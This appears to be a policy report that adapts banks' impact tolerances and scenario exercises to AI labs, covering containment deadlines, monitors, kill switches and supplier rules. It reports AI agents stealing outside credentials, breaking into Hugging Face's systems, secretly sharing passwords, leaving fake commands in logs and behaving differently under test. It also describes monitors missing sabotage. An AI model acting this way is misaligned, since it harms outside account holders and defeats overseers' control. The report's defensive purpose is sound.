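Raising the limit from 64 to 128 affected accounts adds only one doubling period. To double the time available, the lab would have to square the original limit, raising it to 4,096. The speed of spread matters much more, because halving the doubling time halves the time available. A lab should probably put most of its work on this calculation into estimating that speed.

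By the same formula, a more sensitive monitor gives staff more time to respond. If a lab's monitors don't detect the problem until 16 accounts are affected, four of the six doublings have already happened, and staff have 4 hours left in the slow case or 1 hour in the fast one. Detecting it at 8 accounts gives them one more doubling period. Raising the limit to 128 would add the same amount of time but would mean accepting more harm.

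*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) divides a lab's response in much the same way, into the time it takes a monitor to flag an agent's activity, a person to review the flag, and that person to fix the problem. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and staff stopped the run two and a half hours after that. The total is about 2 hours 48 minutes, just within a 3-hour limit. If harm had been doubling every 30 minutes, it would have reached about 49 accounts. If it had been doubling every 20 minutes, the limit would have been 2 hours and OpenAI would have missed it.

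Almost 90% of that time passed after a person had started looking, whereas in the July incident nearly all the delay came before detection. A lab that improved only its monitoring would have fixed the July delay but not the other one.

The limit also has to be a maximum, because averages are misleading when harm compounds. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends designing monitoring to minimise the mean time to detection. *CENTRY* (2026), a mathematical model for tracking AI risk, bounds the expected time to containment, which is made up of a detection term and a response term. Both measures are useful for comparing systems. But suppose a lab contains one incident in 1 hour and the next in 5, and in each the number of affected accounts starts at one and doubles every 30 minutes. The average is 3 hours, exactly on the limit, but the first incident affects 4 accounts and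 the second 1,024.

### Limits not measured in time

Harm rarely grows as smoothly as in the example. An agent may gain access to thousands of accounts at once with one administrator's password, then find nothing new for hours. A lab would therefore need other measures alongside the time limit, such as the number of outside accounts, systems or credentials an agent has reached. It could also treat administrator control of somebody else's system as a breach in itself.

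A complete tolerance might require staff to contain a misbehaving model within 3 hours of its first harmful action or before it affects 64 accounts, whichever comes first, and immediately if it gains administrator control of an outside system.

A limit on the number of stolen credentials can be reached sooner than a limit on elapsed time. OpenAI later established that on 10 July an agent posted 14 Hugging Face users' credentials on the agents' message board. A limit of ten outside credentials would have stopped the tests that day, before the agents stole anything from Hugging Face's production systems, provided somebody was watching the board. A 12-hour limit starting with the first theft would have run out late in the afternoon of 11 July, shortly before the agents ran their first commands on those systems. OpenAI began stopping the runs about 205 hours after the first theft, 17 times as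 long as that limit.

Counts can't replace the time limit, though, because staff often don't know how many systems an agent has reached until long after they have stopped it. They can always measure the time since the earliest suspicious action they know about.

### When people are too slow

A 12-hour limit leaves time for ordinary escalation, in which an engineer checks the alert, wakes a manager and waits for a decision. With a 3-hour limit, the engineer on duty needs authority to act alone.

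For the most severe alerts, OpenAI's current targets allow up to an hour between a monitor's flag and the decision to pause. That leaves 11 hours of a 12-hour limit, or 2 hours of a 3-hour limit, for noticing the behaviour and shutting the model down. If harm doubled every 5 minutes, the limit would be 30 minutes, which is shorter than the hour the targets allow. No on-call schedule would be fast enough, so the shutdown would have to be automatic.

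Gruetzemacher also expects some incidents to move faster than people can make decisions. For accidental loss of control, he recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic interventions that people set up in advance, like the rules that halt trading when a stock market falls too far. For an AI system that is deliberately working against people, he prefers a planned series of escalating measures that somebody has to authorise, because such a system will adapt to the response. This distinction makes sense for drastic steps such as shutting down a national network. It is less useful to a lab in the first half hour of an incident, when staff usually can't tell which kind they have. It seems safer for the lab to pause the model automatically and investigate afterwards whether it was acting deliberately.

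Fast automatic responses are possible, at least in experiments. *AIR* (2026) describes a system that checks an agent's actions against rules while the agent works, then contains and repairs any incident it finds. Its response usually took about as long as the agent's own work on the task, whereas companies typically measure their response to ordinary security breaches in days or months. But the paper measures response time from when an action triggers a rule, so its results don't cover misbehaviour outside the rules.

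By holding an agent's actions until they have been checked, a lab can sometimes avoid a race to shut the agent down before it causes harm. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers an agent that writes code for a company. Shutting the agent down after its bad code has reached a product is too late to prevent the harm, so the paper proposes reviewing every change before it can be deployed anywhere that matters. Some faults will still be found later, and staff will then have to trace and withdraw everything the agent has contributed since its last clean state.

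Review of this kind is slow and expensive. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* notes that monitors with the power to block generally block single actions, which also leaves the agent free to look for a way around them. A lab could pause an agent after, say, its third blocked attempt. For harm that nobody can undo, the maximum containment time is effectively zero, so the tolerance only makes sense if it requires checking actions in advance.

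### Stopping the model or keeping it running

Automatic shutdown makes the conflict with customers worse. Suppose a lab runs a million agent sessions a day and its monitor raises a false alarm in one of every 10,000, or 100 times a day. Few customers would mind if each false alarm paused only the session that triggered it, but shutting the model down for everyone each time would make it nearly unusable.

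How much a lab restricts access should therefore depend on the evidence. *Beyond Training* (2026) sets out four levels for companies that provide access to models: slowing down a user's requests, suspending one customer, retiring a model version, and closing the whole platform. It finds that Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each document part of this. The procedures for retiring a model usually give customers advance notice. This helps customers in normal times, but in an incident the notice period alone would last longer than any sensible containment limit, so a lab would need an emergency procedure that skips it.

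A small stop works only if the fault is confined to the agents it covers. In July, hundreds of agents on separate tasks were sharing passwords and methods, so pausing one would have achieved little. Signs that agents are communicating without permission are a good reason to go straight to a wider stop.

Shutting a model down can hurt outsiders, for example if an ambulance service relies on it. The lab then has to compare another hour of misbehaviour with another hour of outage. Early on, when the alert may be false, the outage can easily do more harm. But if the harm from misbehaviour keeps doubling, it will normally overtake the harm from an outage, and the lab will regret having waited. This is a reason to make the comparison for each service in advance, when nobody is under pressure.

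A lab can stop a misbehaving model sooner if its customers can manage without it. Shelby argues that a fallback that exists only on paper is no protection. A bank that plans to hand an AI system's work back to people needs enough staff who still know how to do it, and it has to practise the handover. The equivalent for a lab is to keep an earlier model ready to take over. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took about a day, which would have used up every limit in the example.

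A lab can still use an availability limit to decide how much to invest in fallbacks, but it should never use the limit to decide when to bring back a withdrawn model. Gruetzemacher warns that relaxing containment before removing the threat recreates the conditions that led to the incident, and OpenAI's restart on 7 July did roughly that. A bank keeps a service off past its limit only as an exception, whereas a lab's normal rule would be to keep the model off until staff had dealt with the cause, even if that took longer than the limit.

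### How a tolerance differs from a risk threshold

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a different kind of limit, a risk threshold, which caps the likelihood and severity of harm that a company will accept. For example, a lab might say that its model must not raise the chance of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Other industries have used such limits for decades. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per hour of flight.

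An impact tolerance does not depend on how likely the failure is. Suppose a lab estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that an agent will escape and take over 10,000 accounts if nobody intervenes. The expected harm is 10 accounts a year, so the model passes if the lab's risk threshold is 50. If the true chance is 1 in 100, the expected harm is 100 accounts a year and the model should have failed. The impact tolerance is the same in both cases. If the limit is 64 accounts and the agent starts with one and doubles its total every 30 minutes, the lab must be able to stop it within 3 hours.

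This is an advantage, because Koessler and colleagues regard unreliable estimates as the main weakness of risk thresholds. The estimates are unreliable because there is little data from past incidents and experts know little about why AI systems fail. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that labs use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and not as the only basis for a decision.

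However, a lab's tolerance, like a bank's, would not account for how often incidents happen. If an agent escaped every week and staff contained it within 2 hours each time, each escape would affect 16 accounts. The lab would never exceed its limit of 64 accounts per escape, yet 832 accounts would be affected in a year. A risk threshold of 50 accounts a year would rule the model out.

When the lab tests itself, it would also have to judge likelihood, by deciding whether a 5-minute doubling time is a plausible scenario. That judgement is much rougher than a numerical estimate of the chance of an escape.

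A lab would do best to use both limits. The risk threshold helps it decide whether to release a model, and the tolerance sets how quickly it must be able to stop the model afterwards. If tests showed that staff could not contain a model within the tolerance, the lab could remove some of the model's access to the internet or to other systems, which should slow the spread of any harm. If that wasn't enough, the lab should not release the model.

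### Objections

Companies necessarily accept some risk whenever they decide to release a model, as Koessler and colleagues point out, and a lab that sets no impact tolerance has accepted an unknown amount. Some people will still object that a tolerance accepts harm, since a limit of 64 accounts seems to imply that 64 people's accounts don't matter. The objection has some force, because a bank's customers chose the bank and can claim compensation from it, while Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests. A lab should therefore use the limit to plan its response, never as permission to cause harm up to that point. It would still have to stop the model as soon as it could, and breaking into an account would be no more lawful because the total was below the limit. For deaths, the objection seems right, because no lab could defend a tolerable number. A lab should instead rely on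 checking actions in advance or on withholding access.

Nobody can draw the harm curve with confidence. Apollo Research describes a "harm trajectory" that people may or may not be able to interrupt, but did not measure how fast harm rises. Setting a tolerance takes less information than estimating risk, because the lab only has to know how quickly things could go wrong, and it can measure some of that. It could time its agents as they break into an isolated copy of a network, and it already has the timeline of the July break-in. These measurements will be rough, so the lab should plan for the fastest speed it considers plausible, not the average.

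Impact tolerances will also go out of date. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) finds the same problem in agreements between countries to pause AI development. A country that keeps to the pause has to detect cheating and respond before its rival can catch up. In the paper's model, the rival needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the agreement but only 5.74 months after two years, because computing power keeps growing. A response time that was safe at the start becomes too slow. A lab faces a similar problem with each new model, so it should recalculate its maximum containment time before every release.

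Undetected harm is the hardest problem. If nobody knows that an agent has broken into something, the clock runs unnoticed, and the lab may believe for months that it is within its limit. Australia's government learned of OpenAI's breaches almost three months after they happened. A lab can reduce the problem by starting the clock at the first unauthorised action, such as an unexpected connection to the internet, without waiting for proof of harm. It can also test its monitors with staged misbehaviour. But *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* warns that such tests probably overstate how much a lab would detect in reality, because both reviewers and models behave differently when they suspect a test. A lab could truthfully report that it had met its limit in every incident it knew about, even if it had missed the worst one.

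Finally, a lab might choose whatever limit it can already meet, and the labs' record gives some reason to worry about this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and that several measure their risk against their competitors', which could let standards slip across the industry. Newer guidance from Canada's AI safety institute on containing agents leaves companies similar freedom, since organisations can adapt it to their own level of risk, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T and Vector researchers develop guidance on AI agent containment*.

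Writing the limit down in advance helps a little, because the lab can't decide after an incident that the damage was acceptable. The Prudential Regulation Authority also requires a bank's board to approve each impact tolerance and the bank to record its reasons for choosing it. The bank should also test scenarios in which it expects to exceed the tolerance, and be able to explain to supervisors why any failure is acceptable. Outsiders may still need to set the limit. Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* reports that AI experts in a recent survey rated thresholds for intolerable risk highly, but commented that the thresholds might work only if legitimate third parties chose them.

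Anyone checking a lab's tolerance should look at how fast the lab assumes harm will grow before looking at the harm limit. A lab that extended a 3-hour maximum to 12 hours by raising the limit would have to tolerate about 17 million affected accounts, which would be obvious. It could get the same 12 hours less conspicuously by assuming that harm doubles every 2 hours instead of every 30 minutes.

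## Do the financial sector's scenario exercises carry over?

A lab that sets a three-hour limit for stopping a misbehaving model still has to find out whether it can meet it. Banks rehearse to check whether they can meet their own limits, and much of how they test staff, alerts and backup systems would work at an AI lab. Choosing what to rehearse is harder for a lab, because it has only a handful of serious incidents to learn from.

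### What the PRA expects of a test

The Prudential Regulation Authority requires firms to test regularly whether they could stay within their impact tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios. Every scenario starts after something has gone wrong, so the test covers response and recovery. If a bank spent the session explaining why its firewall would have kept the attacker out, it would not learn whether it could stay within its impact tolerances.

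Firms can test on paper, by simulation or on live systems. A paper test is usually a tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through what they would do. In a simulation, staff handle staged alerts and messages as if these were real. In a live test, engineers switch something off. The PRA wants firms that change their operations more often to test more often. For an AI lab, that would probably mean a new round of tests with every major model.

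A test has to cover data integrity as well as service availability. RBS's cash machines in 2012 would have passed a test of availability but failed one of data integrity. A lab could rehearse an incident in which staff cannot trust their logs. This scenario is realistic given the fake commands that METR found in OpenAI's transcripts.

The PRA also says that a test should not pose a material risk of causing a disruption. Banks worry about this mainly when they test live systems, but labs have more reason to worry. The Hugging Face break-in began as a test of hacking skill, and Claude Mythos 5 published its software package during a hacking exercise. Both exercises tested models rather than staff, but a lab that let a real model misbehave to see whether its staff noticed would take the same risk.

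Firms can make a scenario harder by taking away more resources or taking them away for longer. They should also include some scenarios in which they expect the plan to fail, so that managers know where it stops working. An AI lab's version of such a scenario might begin with an agent that has already copied its weights to someone else's computer.

### How the financial sector rehearses

Some failures hit many firms at once, and no bank can rehearse those properly alone. In October 2026 the Cross-Market Operational Resilience Group, a partnership of UK financial firms and authorities, simulated disruption to a global cloud provider, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The scenario was plausible, since a real failure at Google Cloud disrupted several UK banks that same month.

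Sector-wide simulations are good at finding gaps between organisations. In Waking Shark II, a British exercise held in November 2013, about 220 people worked through an imagined three-day cyberattack on the markets where financial institutions deal with one another. The organisers concluded that the industry needed a single body to coordinate its communications during an attack. A bank testing only its own systems could have missed that need.

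CBEST, the Bank of England's security testing scheme, checks whether a firm would notice an intruder. Specialists first study who might attack the firm and how. Hired hackers then use those methods against its live systems. Only a small control group inside the firm knows about the test, so the defenders respond as they would to a real attack. The Bank's reviews of these tests have repeatedly found basic weaknesses, such as poor passwords, excessive access rights and monitoring that misses the intruder.

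The European Union's DORA requires the financial firms that authorities select to undergo a similar test at least every three years. This threat-led penetration test is based on intelligence about real attackers. The attack phase lasts at least twelve weeks, and afterwards the attackers and defenders review it together to see what the defenders missed.

Long, secret tests would suit AI labs. OpenAI took eight days to detect its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and an exercise that starts with an alert skips that period. A team could instead spend several weeks quietly imitating a misbehaving agent, to see how long it takes anyone to notice.

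The Bank of England runs cyber stress tests to examine how an incident would affect the financial system. In 2022 it asked firms how they would handle an attack that corrupted the data behind retail payments, and whether they could still complete those payments by the end of the day. The test was exploratory and had no pass mark. Its main lesson for a lab is that reconnecting before anyone has checked the data can do more harm than missing the deadline. The Bank ran another test in 2024.

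### Frontier AI in the financial sector's tests

The Bank's next test, in 2027, will include a scenario involving frontier AI. Business Quarter reports that the test will examine how individual institutions and the wider sector respond to AI-related disruption and restore their services. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of responding firms expected frontier AI's hacking abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

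The Bank is also updating CBEST because attackers' abilities are changing. In *When machines attack*, a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Yong (2026) explains that frontier models can find critical vulnerabilities and carry out complex attacks by themselves, which reduces the skill and time an attacker needs. A test that imitates a small criminal gang working at human speed would now be too easy.

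The Bank planned a separate exercise for December 2026 on how financial authorities would coordinate their responses to several frontier AI incidents at once. It had published no results by 5 December. G7 cyber experts finished a cross-border exercise for the financial sector on 18 May, according to the Bank of Canada's *G7 2026 Cross-Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026). In October, G7 finance ministers approved tabletop exercises on frontier AI, according to *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* (Sellers, 2026).

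The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, says that recent incidents have illustrated how hard it is to control both individual agents and groups of them. But the planned tests are about how banks and financial authorities would cope, so they will not show how quickly a lab could stop the model causing the trouble.

Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports that the Bank is also considering AI for a different kind of test, its next system-wide scenario, which looks at how a shock spreads through markets. The Bank has not yet decided, but officials worry, for example, that trading agents might all react to a crisis in the same way.

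### Exercises on AI loss of control

Governments and researchers have run several exercises on AI emergencies, and participants have struggled even to establish what was happening. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times. Participants played the senior officials who advise the US president and had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself. Many thought that if rogue agents were responsible, an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so widely.

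Hugging Face had a small version of the same problem in July 2026. A lab can help by quickly working out whether an attack came from its own systems.

An exercise in Washington in April 2025 came closer to simulating an emergency at an AI lab. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes how participants received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier lab, followed by signs of foreign interference. They played US agencies, such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign governments, including China's. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual", and doubted that anyone could write one that covered every possibility. He is probably right, but a plan for stopping a model would be useful in most scenarios.

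European officials in three table-top exercises had trouble deciding when an incident became an emergency. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercises, which were held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, fifteen to twenty senior officials played a Cabinet whose government had backed FlowGPT, a fictional model that criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks. Many of the decisions would be the same in a loss of control, although this scenario involved misuse by people.

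Without agreed thresholds, the officials spent time debating what they were facing when they should have been responding. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of how dangerous its model was. In the second half, another company released an equally capable open model with few safeguards, and the government lost its leverage over FlowGPT's developer. OpenAI's on-call staff faced a similar question about thresholds on 27 June 2026 and let the test continue.

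Labs have taken part in some government exercises. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held its first AI exercise in June 2024 at Microsoft's offices in Virginia, with Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia taking part, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). The agency kept the scenario secret, as is normal. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* records a second exercise and a plan to use the lessons in a playbook. Both exercises covered security incidents involving AI and how companies and governments should share information about them.

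Much less is public about what labs rehearse internally. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying its teams "discuss and work through" a range of scenarios. Curi also reports that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are planning for the political reaction to an AI catastrophe, and are focusing mainly on educating members of Congress. Anthropic declined to comment. Z.ai's report of a full live drill, in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025), is still the most concrete claim any of these companies has made.

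The government exercises provide useful evidence about governments but little about how fast a lab could act, because someone playing a Cabinet minister cannot shut down an AI system directly. The findings are also mostly beliefs that participants formed during discussion, and none of the exercises produced a published containment time.

Anthropic has measured one part of the problem, whether its AI monitors detect sabotage. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that the company designed 40 simulated attacks and ran its monitoring on them ten times. The monitors missed 20 of the attacks every time, caught 8 every time, and caught the other 12 only some of the time.

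Those 12 are a good reason to repeat exercises. Suppose a monitor catches a certain attack 60% of the time. A lab that runs the exercise once has a 60% chance of passing and concluding that the monitor works. If it runs the exercise five times, the chance of passing every time is about 8% (0.6^5).

Several proposals would bring labs' exercises closer to those of banks. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) recommends measuring how long staff take to assess an incident and how long an intruder remains in the system, which is very close to containment time. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for both tabletop and operational exercises, because existing models of incident response don't fit frontier AI well. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes a program similar to CBEST, in which the US government would pay expert teams to attack AI systems at frontier companies. The program would start with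 a pilot and add two or three volunteers in the second year.

Most of the scenarios in these proposals involve a human attacker, such as a thief trying to steal the model weights or an insider who tampers with training. A lab also needs to rehearse the case where its own AI system causes the problem without any attack.

### A Friday night at an AI lab

The exercise below is an original design that no lab or regulator has endorsed. It tests whether a lab can stop a deployed agent that is misusing customers' credentials.

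The fictional lab sells an agent that does bookkeeping for small companies and holds the passwords to their online accounts. On a Friday evening, one agent cannot finish a job because its customer's password has expired. It finds another customer's password in a shared file and uses it. It also leaves a note in the file, which agents working for other customers find and copy.

The lab has the three-hour limit from the earlier example, in which the number of affected accounts doubles every 30 minutes and must not exceed 64. To pass, the lab must contain the incident within three hours of the first misuse of a password. By midnight, no agent, and no program an agent has left running, must be able to use the stolen credentials.

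| Time | Accounts affected if nobody has stopped it | Event | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:00 | 1 | An agent logs in with another customer's password. Staff receive no warning | None yet, but the clock has started |
| 21:30 | 2 | The monitor flags the login as "medium" severity | Does a medium alert wake anybody up? |
| 22:00 | 4 | A customer emails to report a strange login. The support desk is closed until Monday | Does the email reach the engineer on duty? |
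| 22:30 | 8 | Similar logins appear from agents working for other customers | Pause one agent, one customer's agents, or all of them? |
| 23:00 | 16 | The executive who normally approves shutdowns is on a plane. A clinic says it needs its agent by morning | Can the engineer act alone? Can the clinic use an older model? |
| 23:30 | 32 | A script that an agent left on a rented server is logging in by itself | Who cancels the passwords, and who calls the hosting company? |
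| 00:00 | 64 | The three hours are up | Pass or fail |
| 00:30 | | A sales manager wants the agents back before customers start work on Saturday | Who approves a restart, and on what evidence? |

The organisers should change the later events if staff act early. For example, if the engineer pauses every agent at 22:00, the organisers can introduce the script on the rented server then, since pausing the agents would not stop it.

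A lab could run this as a tabletop exercise first, mainly to find out whether people agree on who is in charge. But a tabletop exercise cannot measure containment time, because participants can say "we cancel the passwords" in five seconds when doing it might take two hours. To measure that time, the lab should use dummy accounts and a scripted agent, page the engineer without warning, and have staff cancel the dummy passwords.

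It is useful to work out in advance how late an alert can come. If the fictional lab allowed up to an hour between a monitor's flag and a pause, as OpenAI's targets do, and needed 45 minutes to cancel the passwords and stop the script, the monitor would have to raise the alarm by 22:15:

latest alert = 180 − 60 − 45 = 75 minutes after the first misuse

An alert at 21:30 would leave plenty of time. If the monitor missed the problem, the first sign would be the customer's email at 22:00. The lab would then have 15 minutes to spare if somebody read the email immediately, but it would fail if nobody checked customers' emails on Friday nights.

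The surest way to meet the pass mark is to shut everything down at the first alert, so some runs should be false alarms. In one, the second customer could turn out to have allowed the use of its password, and staff would fail if they had cut off every customer before checking. If staff did not know whether a run was a false alarm, they would have to investigate and act at the same time, as they would in a real incident.

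### Too little history

The PRA suggests that firms base scenarios on incidents and near misses, both their own and others'. Banks have many to draw on. In a May 2026 speech, Oakes of the Bank of England cited more than 200 nationally significant cyber incidents in the UK in 2025, up from 89 the year before. But loss of control in the strict sense has never happened, and even contained incidents like the July break-in are rare.

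This is less of a problem than it seems, because the PRA does not expect firms to spend much time on the relative probability of different incidents. A lab can build a scenario by taking a real incident and making one thing worse. For example, the events of July could involve a model that customers depend on, or agents that start on a public holiday.

Near misses are especially valuable for designing exercises when there have been few full incidents. In late May 2026, an OpenAI team saw agents using an improvised message board, though a scenario with hundreds of agents secretly sharing passwords would still have sounded like science fiction to many people that June. An exercise based on the team's observation might have shown the on-call staff why it mattered.

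Hazard analysis can fill some of the remaining gaps. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies a method developed for complex systems such as aircraft. Analysts first list the losses they want to avoid and draw a diagram of who controls what. They then consider how each control could fail, for example because somebody used it too late or not at all, and write scenarios explaining how that could happen. In the Friday exercise, one control is the engineer's power to pause agents. The engineer might use it too late because the monitor labelled the alert "medium", which is a scenario worth rehearsing. The paper suggests that companies share such scenarios with governments for use in tabletop exercises.

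The method finds possible failures without relying on history, but it does not show which are plausible. Someone still has to choose which to test, and a lab may prefer scenarios it can pass. TSB's rehearsals before its 2018 migration were too easy. This risk would be smaller if outsiders picked some of the scenarios, as the authorities do when they design sector-wide tests for banks.

### When the model recognises the test

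Unlike a power cut, a model might behave better when it is being watched, as Somani and colleagues warn. Small changes in the set-up can also matter a great deal, even if the model does not detect the test, as OpenAI found when it repeated its hacking test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

The model does not need to take part in the Friday exercise. The exercise tests the monitor, the staff and the off switch, and a scripted agent can trigger all three without any risk of getting out of control. A lab could also trigger them by replaying records of real misbehaviour, including the transcripts from July.

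Scripts only include what somebody has already thought of, and they do not react when staff try to stop them. A human team can play the agent and adapt. METR did something like this when it spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and, as Axios reports, found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. But people may not think of the tricks that a capable model would use. A lab could learn some of those by letting a real model attack a sealed copy of its systems, but the copy might not be as sealed as the lab thinks. In July, OpenAI wrongly believed that its test environment was sealed.

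Scenario exercises don't measure how likely a model is to misbehave or how well it would hide its misbehaviour. A lab that passes has shown that it can stop the behaviour it rehearsed once a monitor or a customer notices it. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI capabilities. If so, exercises that begin with an alert will make labs look better prepared than they are.

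Staff can recognise a test too, and they will probably work faster if they do. CBEST addresses this by telling only a small control group about the test, which a lab could copy fairly easily.

### When the tools depend on the suspect

During an outage, a bank's engineers can usually trust their diagnostic software, but an AI lab's staff may be using the misbehaving model, or a closely related one, to read the logs and write the fix. The monitor that raised the alert may also be an AI model. METR's investigators were in a similar position when they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was involved in the attack, to read the July transcripts.

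An exercise can expose this kind of dependence without harming anyone. Halfway through the Friday scenario, the organisers could announce that nobody may use the suspect model or any other in its family, then see whether staff can still search the logs and find the right command to cancel the passwords.

One remedy is to use a model from another developer, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2. Another is to use an older model from the same lab, but it may be too weak to notice what a newer one is doing and may share some of its faults. DORA's rule on separate backup systems suggests a sensible principle, though it wasn't written for AI monitors.

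The off switch should work without a model. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch that can halt a single request, an agent or a whole company's account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. Axios quotes the company as saying that the shutdown holds even if the agent tries to evade it. A lab should test such a claim before relying on it, ideally by having the team that played the misbehaving agent try to regain access.

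## Do rules on shared suppliers fit AI labs?

Lab staff who use a suspect model to investigate an incident depend on a system they may have to switch off. Banks are getting into a similar position because many now build on models from the same few companies. Financial regulators already have rules for suppliers that many firms share. These rules would suit an AI lab fairly well if its service failed by accident, but much less well if the lab had to withdraw it on purpose.

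### Two layers of responsibility

A bank stays responsible for every service it buys. It has to judge how important each supplier is, check the supplier before relying on it, and plan for the supplier's failure. These duties are the same whether the supplier is a small software company or Microsoft.

But a bank can't see how many other banks would lose the same service at once, and it has little power over a supplier much larger than itself. A second layer of rules therefore applies to the suppliers. In the UK, the Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party if a failure in its services to financial firms could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA then oversee those services directly. According to the FCA's *Critical third parties*, this oversight adds to the bank's own duties and does not replace them.

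Contracts don't fill the gap. A cloud contract often divides the work of keeping a service secure between the supplier and the customer. In a joint 2024 statement, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the FCA and the Bank of England point out that this division takes account of only the two parties, and not of what happens when the supplier fails all its customers at once.

### What a critical third party has to do

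The UK rules took effect on 1 January 2025, but they bind a company only once the Treasury has designated it. Most of them cover only its systemic services, meaning those whose failure could threaten the financial system. For each of these, the company has to:

- map the resources behind the service, and tell regulators if it changes the maximum level of disruption it considers tolerable;
- keep an incident playbook and rehearse it using severe but plausible scenarios;
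- report serious incidents in phases, and give customers enough timely information to manage their own risks;
- manage the risks from its own suppliers, and take reasonable steps to make the essential ones cooperate with regulators;
- name a contact whom regulators can reach outside office hours during an incident;
- prepare for the service to end unexpectedly, for example because the company has gone bankrupt.

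Much of this comes from the rules for banks, including the assumption that incidents are inevitable. The regulators can also order a critical third party to do something or stop doing it.

The definition of disruption includes a service "not performing as intended", so it covers wrong answers as well as downtime, as Shelby's proposal for banks' AI systems does. The Prudential Regulation Authority gives the example of many firms relying on one AI model from a critical third party. If the model's performance drifted, the firms might all make the same bad trades.

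The EU's DORA has the same two layers, but it covers only information and communication technology, whereas the UK can designate any kind of supplier. The EU's financial supervisory authorities choose the suppliers, while in the UK the Treasury does. EU overseers can issue recommendations and fine a supplier for withholding information, but unlike UK regulators, they cannot give it binding orders. DORA also requires a critical supplier from outside the EU to set up a subsidiary there within a year if banks are to keep using it, which the UK does not require.

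If a supplier ignores the recommendations, national authorities in the EU can, as a last resort, make financial firms suspend their use of its service. If the supplier were an AI lab, this would resemble a forced shutdown, but the model would keep running for everyone outside finance.

### Do the designations cover AI models?

| Date | Authority | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | EU | 19 technology and services firms |
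| 13 July 2026 | UK | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle |
| 17 November 2026 | UK | BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 |

*UK to Regulate Cloud Service Providers Microsoft, Google And Others* (Claims Journal, 2026) gives the EU figure, and *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) gives the five newest names on the UK list. The UK government expects its list to stay short, although the law sets no limit.

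Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on either list. The UK's list has nine cloud, data, payments and investment technology companies. The government's July announcement, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026), limits oversight to these companies' systemic services for the financial sector and excludes their wider operations. It names the companies but not the services, so outsiders can't tell whether any AI model is included.

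A lab could still come under some oversight indirectly. Banks can buy some labs' models through a cloud provider. If regulators treated this service as systemic and the model was essential to it, the provider would have to take reasonable steps to make the lab cooperate and share information. Google is a special case because the same group owns both a designated cloud company and a frontier AI lab. The rules bind only the designated company, but regulators can demand information from the rest of its group.

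In January 2026, MPs on the Treasury Committee recommended designating AI and cloud providers that the financial sector depends on. The committee welcomed the four cloud designations but said the government may later need to designate specific AI firms, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026). The Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* describes work with industry on concentration risk, which arises when many firms depend on the same few suppliers, including suppliers of models.

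A large outage at one supplier seems to make the UK more likely to designate suppliers of that kind as critical third parties. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* reports that a cloud failure in October 2025 affected numerous financial firms, nine months before the first UK designations. No AI model has yet caused a comparable failure in British banking.

### How much finance depends on a few AI companies

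The best UK evidence is a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA run every two years. The latest edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), appeared on 26 October and covers 196 firms, 105 of which answered the full set of questions.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all AI systems that outside suppliers provide | 17% | 33% | 39% |
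| Share of the most important AI systems that outside suppliers provide | | 35% | 53% |
| Three largest cloud providers' share of reported cloud suppliers | | 73% | 79% |

The 2026 figures come from Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026) and DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The 2026 cloud figure also includes computing power, and different firms answered each time, so small changes in the figures mean little.

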